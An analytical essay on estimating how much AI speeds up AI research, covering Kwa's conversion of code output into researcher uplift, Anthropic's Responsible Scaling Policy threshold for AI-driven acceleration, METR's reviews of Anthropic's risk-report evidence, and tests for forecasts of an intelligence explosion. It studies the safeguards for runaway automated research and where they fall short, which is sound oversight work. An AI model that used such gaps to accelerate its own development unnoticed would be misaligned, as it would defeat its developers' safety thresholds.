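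An academic might spend 36 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and 4 hours using AI to build a website. Without AI, the website would take 30 times as long, or 120 hours. The whole week's work would then take 156 hours, so her speedup is 3.9x. But she would never have spent three weeks on a website. If the website is worth as much to her as 6 hours of her ordinary work, the week is worth 42 hours of ordinary work, and AI has made her only 1.05 times as productive.

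If she manages her time sensibly, the website is worth at least the 4 hours of ordinary work she gave up for it, but less than 120 hours, or she would have built it by hand. Her true uplift is therefore between 1x and 3.9x, the speedup on her present tasks.

The same difference arises when AI speeds up a researcher's main work. Suppose she spent half her week coding before AI and still does, but now codes 8 times as fast. Without AI, this week's work would take her four weeks for the code and half a week for the rest, a speedup of 4.5x. If she did her old week's tasks with AI, she would finish them only 1.78 times as fast, because they include much less code. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and other work, her true uplift is 2.83x. Asking researchers about both sets of tasks would at least give a range containing the true figure.

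METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were thinking of the tasks they now do with AI. Anthropic says its question was about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes entirely new projects, but a project they would have worked on anyway can still include dashboards and extra checks that nobody would have made without AI.

Session transcripts have the same limitation. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts to estimate how much time seven METR technical staff saved on tasks they did with Claude Code. The estimates ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on each person's uplift. The staff chose which tasks to give Claude, and the analysis leaves out the rest of their work.

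Time savings can also understate the value of AI, for instance when it lets a researcher attempt something important that they could not have done before. METR expects that time savings usually overstate it. Task selection had the opposite effect in METR's second trial, where developers held back the tasks on which AI would save them the most time.

### Working back from code output

Companies can also estimate the speedup from records of merged code, which don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to join a trial. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per person per day as they did before coding agents. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

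In July 2026, Kwa published a method for converting the 8x into researcher uplift. He assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI gives no help with anything else. If σ is 1, the uplift is code output raised to the power of coding's share of time, so 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

An estimate of the speedup depends heavily on σ if it starts from coding speed, but hardly at all if it starts from code output. The table compares the two approaches, using Kwa's results for code output.

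| σ | Uplift if coding is 8x as fast | Uplift if code output is 8x | Coding speed needed for 8x output | Time then spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.18x | 2.75x | 23x | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83x | 2.83x | 8x | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5x | 2.91x | 4.8x | 83% |

The amount of code researchers produce already reflects how they have changed their use of time in response to faster coding. If extra code is of little use without other work, they move most of their time away from coding. To produce 8 times as much code in the remaining time, they must write it about 23 times as fast, and they also get much more of their other work done. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, they spend most of the week coding, so a coding speedup of under 5x is enough to produce the same amount. In both cases, the uplift is close to 2.83x.

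That the results are so close is partly luck. Near σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the effect of σ is

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

where U is researcher uplift, M the multiple of code output and β coding's share of time before AI. The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, which means M is about 7.4. At 8 it is still only 0.08. For much larger values of M, the method loses its advantage. If output reached 50x, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.7x to 13.5x.

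Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI, than to σ. He set β at 50% because that was roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable, and he is very unsure of it. If the share was a third, 8x output would imply an uplift of 2x, and if it was 70%, the uplift would be 4.3x. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had coding agents.

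### Correcting for what the code is worth

The 2.83x figure depends on the assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. It may be worth less, partly because AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. When Kwa accounts for this, much of the extra output is low-stakes code, and researcher uplift falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x, depending on how much of the coding was low-stakes before AI.

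AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI. Their accepted changes added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing the raw 8x increase by 1.83 leaves a real increase of about 4.4x. Combined with the correction for uneven speedups, this gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

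Kwa doubts that wordier code accounts for much more than half of the eightfold rise. Output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Later models don't seem much wordier than the ones Anthropic was using in 2025, so most of the later growth should be real. But he notes that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could let it become more bloated.

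Some of the new code works but does little for research. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo an entire statistical analysis for a single check. His equations already assume that extra code becomes less valuable as researchers produce more of it, but they would still overstate uplift if researchers write code because it is fun, or spend more time on it than it is worth.

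His colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's engineers produce closer to 2.5 times as much real code as before. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Rush finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. He is also more worried about how Anthropic counts engineers. The average covers everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so it could rise just because occasional contributors stopped writing code.

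If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's job 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. Weighing all of this, he puts the uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5x, and thinks only very large corrections would bring it below 2x. His evidence against corrections that large is reasonable for wordiness but weak for low-value code, because he has examples of such code at METR but no measurement of how much Anthropic produces.

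### From 8x to less than 2x

Under Greenblatt's rule, a researcher uplift of 2.83x gives a progress multiplier of 1.77x. Anthropic's engineers could therefore produce 8 times as much code while its researchers got 2.8 times as much done and its software improved 1.8 times as fast. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. The table applies the same rules to the other estimates.

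| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush's corrections to code output | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 8x code output, uncorrected | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Staff survey for Mythos Preview | 4x | 2.15x | 1.75x |

The overall pace less than doubles under all of these estimates, so staff could be right about a 4x uplift even if their company reports an overall speedup below 2x. But this conclusion depends on the exponent for labour. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.55, a true 4x uplift would make the overall pace 2.1 times as fast.

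Lifland and colleagues later inferred an overall pace of 1.7x from METR's October assessment. Under Greenblatt's central exponent, that pace would require a researcher uplift of about 3.7x, well above Kwa's estimate for the second quarter. The uplift may have grown over the summer, labour may matter more than Greenblatt assumes, or the 1.7x figure may be too high.

### Anthropic's 2x threshold

Anthropic has to decide whether AI has doubled the pace of progress because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes this a threshold for extra precautions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace to roughly two years of progress in one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so faster progress from hiring or buying chips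 doesn't bring a model closer to the threshold.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model, begins with the overall pace of progress, because AI could not have doubled that pace if the company's models were improving no faster than before. Anthropic measured the pace with its own version of Epoch's capability index, which includes many unpublished benchmarks. Scores leading up to Mythos Preview had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the start of the faster period. The company therefore couldn't rule out a doubling on this basis and had to ask whether AI had caused the acceleration.

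Anthropic concluded that AI was not the main cause, largely because the people behind the advances it could identify said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the advances are secret. Interviews about major advances could also miss small amounts of help from AI across many experiments.

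Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is evidence against taking employees' first impressions literally, though the company did not look for contributions that people had overlooked.

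The system card also argues that the faster trend reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show that Mythos Preview itself crosses the threshold. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one.

Anthropic estimated Mythos Preview's own effect on progress by combining the 4x from its staff poll with an estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. The result was a multiplier below 2x. Anthropic did not publish the second estimate or the data behind it. Kwa quotes the company's description of the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling, and says he can't assess its method because it isn't public. A multiplier below 2x is plausible given the figures outsiders have, but they can't check Anthropic's estimate that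 a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed.

Anthropic relied mainly on a less quantitative assessment to conclude that Mythos Preview doesn't cross the threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged from employees' experience that the model was not close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic thought AI was unlikely to double the pace of progress without either abilities broad enough to replace these employees or extreme skill in some central part of AI research, which it expected staff to notice.

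Anthropic reached similar conclusions about later models. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 was on the expected trend and well below Anthropic's human engineers in AI research, and reported that METR's testing supported this. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. These findings concern one threshold, and a researcher uplift of 2x or 3x would be consistent with all of them.

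### METR's review of the evidence

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR, which had access to some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

Anthropic's risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, even though a 45% chance would be alarming.

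Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the employees who gave the lowest answer. It said the five had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no evidence of strong pressure, but warned that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when their employer asks them again. The survey's wording may have had a similar effect, since it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly gave the lower answer.

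Anthropic's survey for Mythos Preview was also small, with 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not ask anyone to reconsider this time, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

METR also objected that the February report treated full automation as the main danger. If AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction, progress could become much faster without any model fully replacing a researcher. A survey about replacing researchers could miss this acceleration.

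METR accepted the report's conclusion largely because METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Public use can't provide such evidence about a model that a company uses only internally. Outside scrutiny also depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, though it made no redactions, and METR wants companies in future to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review for the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

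METR recommends that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and either offer an option for a chance below 1% or let respondents choose any percentage. It also suggests that Anthropic report evidence that doesn't depend on employees' opinions, such as how quickly its algorithms become more efficient and how much it spends on each input to research.

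## How single-multiplier forecasts can be tested

A forecaster who starts from one month's speedup figure also has to assume how AI's help will change with the next model and how much faster research will then go. Even a perfectly accurate figure therefore wouldn't show that the forecast is right, but later observations can contradict its assumptions.

### Three claims that could fail

| Claim | Data needed | Result that would refute it |
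|---|---|---|
| AI's speedups on different research tasks rise together | How long people take on a fixed set of tasks of each type, without AI and with each new model | Over several models, coding speedups grow much faster than speedups in choosing experiments |
| Laboratories with the same multiplier progress alike afterwards | Multipliers, task profiles and later progress for laboratories or teams that get the same new model | Those whose speedup came mostly from coding repeatedly gain less |
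| Progress quickens by the predicted amount as uplift rises | Uplift measured the same way at two dates, growth in computing power, and capability scores dated by when training finished | The pace stays outside a range that the forecaster set in advance |

Nobody has published speedups for every type of research task, so the evidence on whether they rise together is indirect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) updated METR's time horizons, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical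 arguments.

These results show that AI's abilities are uneven, which is consistent with a single-multiplier forecast. AI may be far worse at judgement than at coding and still speed up both by the same percentage with each release. To refute the forecast, METR would have to repeat the tasks with later models and find that the gap between judgement and coding had widened.

An easier test uses records of how researchers spend their time. If every task's speedup rose equally, each task's share of the week would stay the same, so a large shift of hours into or out of coding would count against a single multiplier. Unchanged hours would prove little, because when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is 1, researchers keep the same hours even if the speedups diverge.

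The claim about laboratories is harder to test with whole companies. In the earlier example, laboratories A and B both start with an uplift of 1.78x, and a new model raises A's to 1.88x and B's to 3.56x. If software accounts for half of a baseline of 14 index points a year, A would then progress at about 17 points a year and B at about 21. B's lead after a year would be about four points, which could be hard to detect because the 90% interval around a single model's score can be more than six points wide. Real companies also differ in their chips and staff, which could account for some of the gap.

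Teams within one company would make a better comparison, since they share the same models and stock of chips. The company could pair teams that report the same uplift but do different amounts of coding, then compare their gains from the next model. Equal gains wouldn't show that the task profile is uniform, because at σ = 2, laboratories A and B stay almost level despite their different profiles.

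### Working through the trend test

To test the claim about pace, suppose Epoch's index would rise by 14 points a year without AI's help, half from better software and half from training compute. With Greenblatt's central labour exponent of 0.55,

points a year = 7 + 7 × uplift^0.55

The surveys at Anthropic put uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in March 2026. The formula gives 14.9 points a year for 1.25x and 22.0 for 4x, so progress should have become about 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how much the prediction changes with the exponent and the true uplift.

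| Uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| 1.55x | 15.0 | 15.9 | 16.5 |
| 2.5x | 16.2 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| 4x | 17.6 | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| 12x | 21.8 | 34.5 | 46.9 |

The assumption that half of progress comes from software is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would add 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year on their original scale. That is slightly more than half, but their range is 0.1 to 0.5. Over that range, the predicted pace at 4x uplift varies from 17 to 29 points a year.

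Epoch's public data show a slower pace than 22 points a year. Using results up to September 2026, Epoch estimated a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, scored 167, a gain of about 16 points a year.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the single multiplier than it seems, because uplift was still below 4x when that period began. If uplift climbed steadily from 1.25x to 4x over the winter and then stayed there, the index should have risen about 21 points between the two models. It rose 17, and would have risen 16 at an unchanged rate of 15 points a year. The data fit steady progress better, but the four-point shortfall is within the uncertainty of the two scores. The test also combines a survey of Anthropic's staff with a record set by OpenAI's models.

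### Newer data from inside Anthropic

METR's October assessment compares reports from Anthropic's staff with the scores of Anthropic's models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

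If those reports are accurate and uplift grew at a steady percentage rate from 1.25x in autumn 2025 to 4x in March 2026 and 12x in October, the formula gives an average of about 23 points a year. That is roughly 1.7 times the pace without AI's help and well inside METR's interval. The staff's figures therefore fit Anthropic's own index quite well, though they predict too much progress on Epoch's index.

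This agreement is weak support for the formula. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the Slack polls behind the 12x very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain differs from a company's. If uplift was 2.5x throughout the year, the formula gives a pace only 1.3 times the baseline, which is too slow to match the benchmark scores. That pace would be at the bottom of the range in METR's broader judgement, which is that the true acceleration could be anywhere between 1.3x and 3x.

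AI also may not have caused all of the acceleration. METR was confident that it wasn't due to faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. By that estimate, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which corresponds to an uplift of about 5x in the formula.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, made a similar calculation in reverse. She started from a doubling of overall progress, which would need software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup. She then squared the range, on the assumption that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and got an uplift of 4x to 9x. She raised this to about 10x because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

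Cotra noted that her estimate was surprisingly close to the 12x that staff reported, but she called it very uncertain. Before the adjustment for harder ideas, a labour exponent of 0.7 would give 2.7x to 4.8x, and an exponent of 0.3 would give 10x to 39x. Her calculation also assumes the relationship between uplift and progress that the trend test is supposed to check, so it can show what uplift Anthropic would need but can't confirm that the formula is right.

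### What could rescue a failed forecast

If a prediction of 22 points a year failed, the forecaster could blame the data, the uplift estimate or something missing from the formula. Some of these explanations lead to further predictions that can also fail.

Companies use models internally before they release them, so a public index can miss recent progress. METR saw results from three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier given an acceleration of 1.7x, and that METR's 1.9x was higher because it included the new models. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress.

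A forecaster can check this defence by dating each model from the end of its training and waiting for the scores of unreleased models. If the public pace is still 15 points a year once those models are out, the lag doesn't explain the difference. The lag already seems too small to explain all of it, since Anthropic's index showed 1.7x without the new models while Epoch's stayed close to its trend. The rest probably comes from the benchmarks, the baseline period or Epoch's coverage of the whole industry.

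Waiting is a problem, however, if a company needs the answer to decide on precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The surveys may overstate uplift. If uplift in March was Greenblatt's 1.55x instead of 4x, the formula gives 16 points a year, in line with Epoch's data. Trials can check this, and so can Kwa's method of inferring uplift from code output. His estimate of 2.5x for the second quarter gives about 19 points a year. But lowering the uplift to match Epoch's index makes METR's 1.9x harder to explain. It also leaves less growth in uplift to extrapolate, so later forecasts should change too.

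The formula doesn't account for software tending to become harder to improve. Suppose software efficiency would triple each year without AI's help, and β, the measure of this growing difficulty in METR's simpler model, is 0.5. If uplift jumped to 4x and stayed there, the pace would fall from 22 points a year to about 17 after one year. Across that model's range for β, the pace after one year would be between 15.5 and 18.5.

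Diminishing returns to research can explain a burst of progress that fades, but not a pace that never rises. A company could test this explanation by recording how much research each efficiency gain takes. If the amount doesn't increase as software improves, the forecaster needs another explanation.

Anthropic's index may not measure the progress that AI's help produces. Infobae reports that METR raised two cautions, which could mean the 1.9x figure is too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

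Progress can also be measured in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 base models that OpenAI tested on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Because the test text stayed the same, a changing mix of benchmarks can't explain the faster decline.

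But a sevenfold change is far larger than the formula can plausibly explain. If log-perplexity fell in proportion to gains on Epoch's index, AI would need to make researchers about 100 times as productive to cause it. Larger pretraining runs may explain much of the change, or equal steps in log-perplexity may not correspond to equal steps in ability. The measure is evidence that something changed at OpenAI in early 2026, but it doesn't show that AI's help with research was the cause.

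Revenue is a scale that doesn't depend on tests. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth approaches tenfold even if neither company speeds up. A capability index that tracks the best model from any company can speed up in the same way when a faster-growing company takes the lead.

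A forecaster can partly check for distortion by repeating the test on several scales and on a fixed set of benchmarks, but she can't check a claim that "true" capability accelerated and no measure captured it. She could also explain away a slower result than she predicted by lowering the labour exponent, since a change from 0.55 to 0.3 reduces the predicted pace at 4x uplift from 22 to 17.6. To make the test meaningful, she should publish the exponent, the expected lag and the scale before the scores come in.

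Outsiders still have little information with which to test these forecasts. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

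### More automation without faster progress

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, the writer Ramez Naam argued that AI had taken over more of the work of research without making AI improve faster. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* relies mainly on OpenAI's data on tasks its researchers gave to agents. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than on average.

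By contrast, Epoch's rule of thumb for converting index scores gives an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times OpenAI's figure, and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Naam thinks the gap is too large to be explained only by differences between the tasks. He also points out that an AI system would have to complete many tasks in a row to do research alone. If each attempt succeeds 86% of the time and nobody repairs the failures, a chain of ten tasks succeeds only 22% of the time.

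A constant gap between benchmarks and real research wouldn't harm a forecast much, because the forecaster could correct for it by dividing by 16. A widening gap would do more harm, and a research horizon that stays at 15 minutes while benchmark horizons grow implies that the gap is widening. But researchers may give agents harder tasks as models improve, so a 15-minute task in July may have been harder than one in January. OpenAI also reported that success rates generally rose over those months, so a flat 80% horizon doesn't mean that nothing improved.

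Naam also estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. AI could still be speeding up research already, since feedback at a fifth of the required strength would turn a 1% increase in research effort into a 1.25% increase.

The public trend also couldn't have shown much acceleration by September, even with a large rise in automation. Between February and August, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%. That could imply an uplift of 1.35x, which would raise the index's pace by about 1.3 points a year and add less than one extra point over six months.

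Progress can also stay steady while AI speeds up research if ideas are getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that an intelligence explosion is less likely because each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. But if progress is getting harder, it might have slowed to 10 points a year without AI, and a steady 15 would then mean that AI had made it 1.5 times as fast.

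METR's assessment is the most direct reply to Naam, since it found both faster progress and a probable cause, but it covers only one company and relies on evidence that outsiders can't see. Noahpinion also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous problems within a few years. Patel thinks both fields reward persistence in collecting easy gains. The comparison works best for tasks such as making code run faster. It works less well for choosing research directions, because mathematicians can check a finished proof, but nobody can immediately tell whether a research programme was a good choice.

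### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project tests its forecasts by comparing events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario gives values for several quantities over time. The project's forecasters estimate the actual values, compare how fast each has changed with the scenario's pace, and combine the results. In August 2026, they put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

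At 75% of the scenario's pace, they would expect the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo adds that 60% would mean early 2028. Both dates fit a scenario in which it arrives in about January 2027, 21 months after publication, because 21 months of progress would take 28 months at 75% of that pace and 35 months at 60%. By the same calculation, the full range of 70% to 90% gives arrival dates between March and October 2027.

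The forecasters had changed the method since their previous grading. They dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025. They left out the computing budget of China's leading developer because they had too little data. They also began to estimate separately how much public and internal models speed up software research. These changes are reasonable, but they make it harder to compare the new pace with the old one.

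Uplift had a much lower pace than most of the other measures. The forecasters attribute this partly to lowering their estimate of uplift in early 2025 below what the scenario assumed. In late 2024, researchers estimated a speedup of only 1.1x to 1.2x, which fits a low starting point.

An invented example shows how much the revision matters. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising linearly from 1.3x to 1.9x over 16 months, but the real figure at the end is 1.6x. The scenario reached 1.6x after eight months, so real progress has been half as fast. But if uplift actually started at 1.1x, it has risen by 0.5, compared with 0.6 in the scenario, which is 83% as fast. Uplift is still well behind the scenario's schedule, but most of the delay existed at the start. The AI Futures Project says that the low score reflects a real delay, but that "pace" is a less natural description of it.

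Small errors in the starting value also distort estimates of growth. Greenblatt privately estimated the uplift to research labour in 2026 at 1.7x. If the estimates from late 2024 refer to the same quantity, the uplift started at either 1.1x or 1.2x, a difference that few researchers would notice in their own work. Over the 20 months between the estimates, the gain over 1x doubled every 7 months if it started at 0.1, or every 11 months if it started at 0.2.

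The largest error was in the forecast for a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, which showed no progress. The forecasters suspect that they chose a poor measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters who question only the measures that contradict their forecasts will overrate their own accuracy.

Naam disputes the grade itself. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would complete 11-hour coding tasks 80% of the time by July 2026, which is 44 times the length of OpenAI's research tasks at that success rate. After METR's assessment, however, Zvi described research acceleration as several months ahead of the scenario. People can honestly place the world behind, near or ahead of the scenario, depending on the measure they use.

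Even a fair grade of 75% is weak evidence of whether a single multiplier works. AI's help hardly matters in the scenario's first year, so forecasts with weak and strong feedback would earn similar grades. The forecasts diverge later, when the scenario's progress speeds up and a world with weaker feedback falls further behind. A pace that stays at 75% through 2027 would be much better evidence for the scenario's account of feedback than the grade from August 2026.

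### Measurements that would do better

Chan and colleagues describe 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several would test the claims behind a single multiplier.

| Metric | What it would help to test | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Whether progress quickens as predicted | Moderate to high | Other causes can also improve efficiency |
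| Time researchers spend on each activity | Whether task speedups rise together | Moderate | Priorities also change for other reasons |
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Speedups on separate tasks | Moderate | Participants' skills vary from trial to trial |
| Staff surveys for each type of task | Differences between tasks and teams | High | Self-reports are unreliable |

The fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance is especially useful because it separates software progress from the effect of larger training runs. In the worked example, raising uplift from 1.25x to 4x makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast but software progress 1.9 times as fast, which is easier to detect. However, better algorithms may help more in larger runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were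 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. A company that only built larger models could therefore appear to have sped up its algorithmic research.

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time with software that classifies what is on their screens. It could distinguish between designing experiments, writing code and checking an AI system's work. Staff might object to the monitoring, and the software would miss someone thinking about a problem on a walk. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies report how they divide spending and computing power, which would be fairly easy. A growing share of computing power going to internal AI workers would show that automation was increasing, but not whether it made research faster.

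Researchers can use benchmark data to detect an acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress to test how quickly their method would detect it. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months if all models accelerated. With eight times as much noise, it took about four times as long. The method's false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period they examined.

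An alarm is therefore modest evidence that progress has sped up. If a forecaster starts with even odds of a speedup, and the method catches every real one, an alarm raises her probability to only 72%. The change in the worked example is also smaller than the ones Ho and colleagues simulated. A method that detects only a doubling of pace could miss an increase from 15 to 22 points a year even with perfect data. An alarm can't show whether AI, hiring or a new training method caused the change.

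A randomised experiment could test a single-multiplier forecast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for experiments on the returns to research. A company could also measure AI's help by giving a new model to half its teams, chosen at random, and making the others wait two months, so no team would have to give up AI entirely. The difference between the groups would show how much the new model adds, and results for separate tasks would show which ones it helps with. If teams with the same earlier uplift gained very different amounts depending on how much they coded, the single multiplier would have failed.

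The teams would not be fully independent. Those without the new model would still benefit from tools that the others built, which would make the gain look smaller. If the teams with the model ran more experiments and took chips from the rest, the gain would look larger. The company could limit the second problem by fixing each team's share of chips. Two months is also too short to judge research directions, so the experiment would measure the model's effect on coding and debugging better than its effect on research taste.

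Forecasters could run another test without a company's cooperation. Before a model comes out, they could register the speedups they expect on each type of task, the rule for combining them, and a separate forecast based only on the overall multiplier. Suppose laboratory A's overall speedup starts at 1.78x and AI's coding speedup then doubles. A forecaster who doubled the overall speedup would predict 3.56x, while one who applied Amdahl's law to the task profile would predict 1.88x. If a later trial found 2x, the first forecast would be 78% too high and the second 6% too low.

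One such result could be luck, but a similar pattern across five or six models would be hard to dismiss as luck. Registering the combination rule matters as much as registering the speedups, because a forecaster who can choose σ after seeing the results can make almost any task profile fit.

### A pilot forecast of threefold acceleration

Soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a threefold acceleration was. It would count as threefold if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

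The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after the main training run were the part of progress most likely to accelerate. They considered a large acceleration in physical computing power unlikely.

The forecasters then considered hypothetical results that could change their minds. Assuming AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Neither group thought superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be very informative, since many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more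 sceptical.

The uplift needed to triple the baseline rate depends heavily on which baseline is used. Three times 14 points a year is 42, which would take an uplift of about 19x in the worked example. But Epoch's index rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. If that was also the pace of effective compute from 2018, three times the baseline is 24 points a year, close to the 22 that the formula gives for a 4x uplift.

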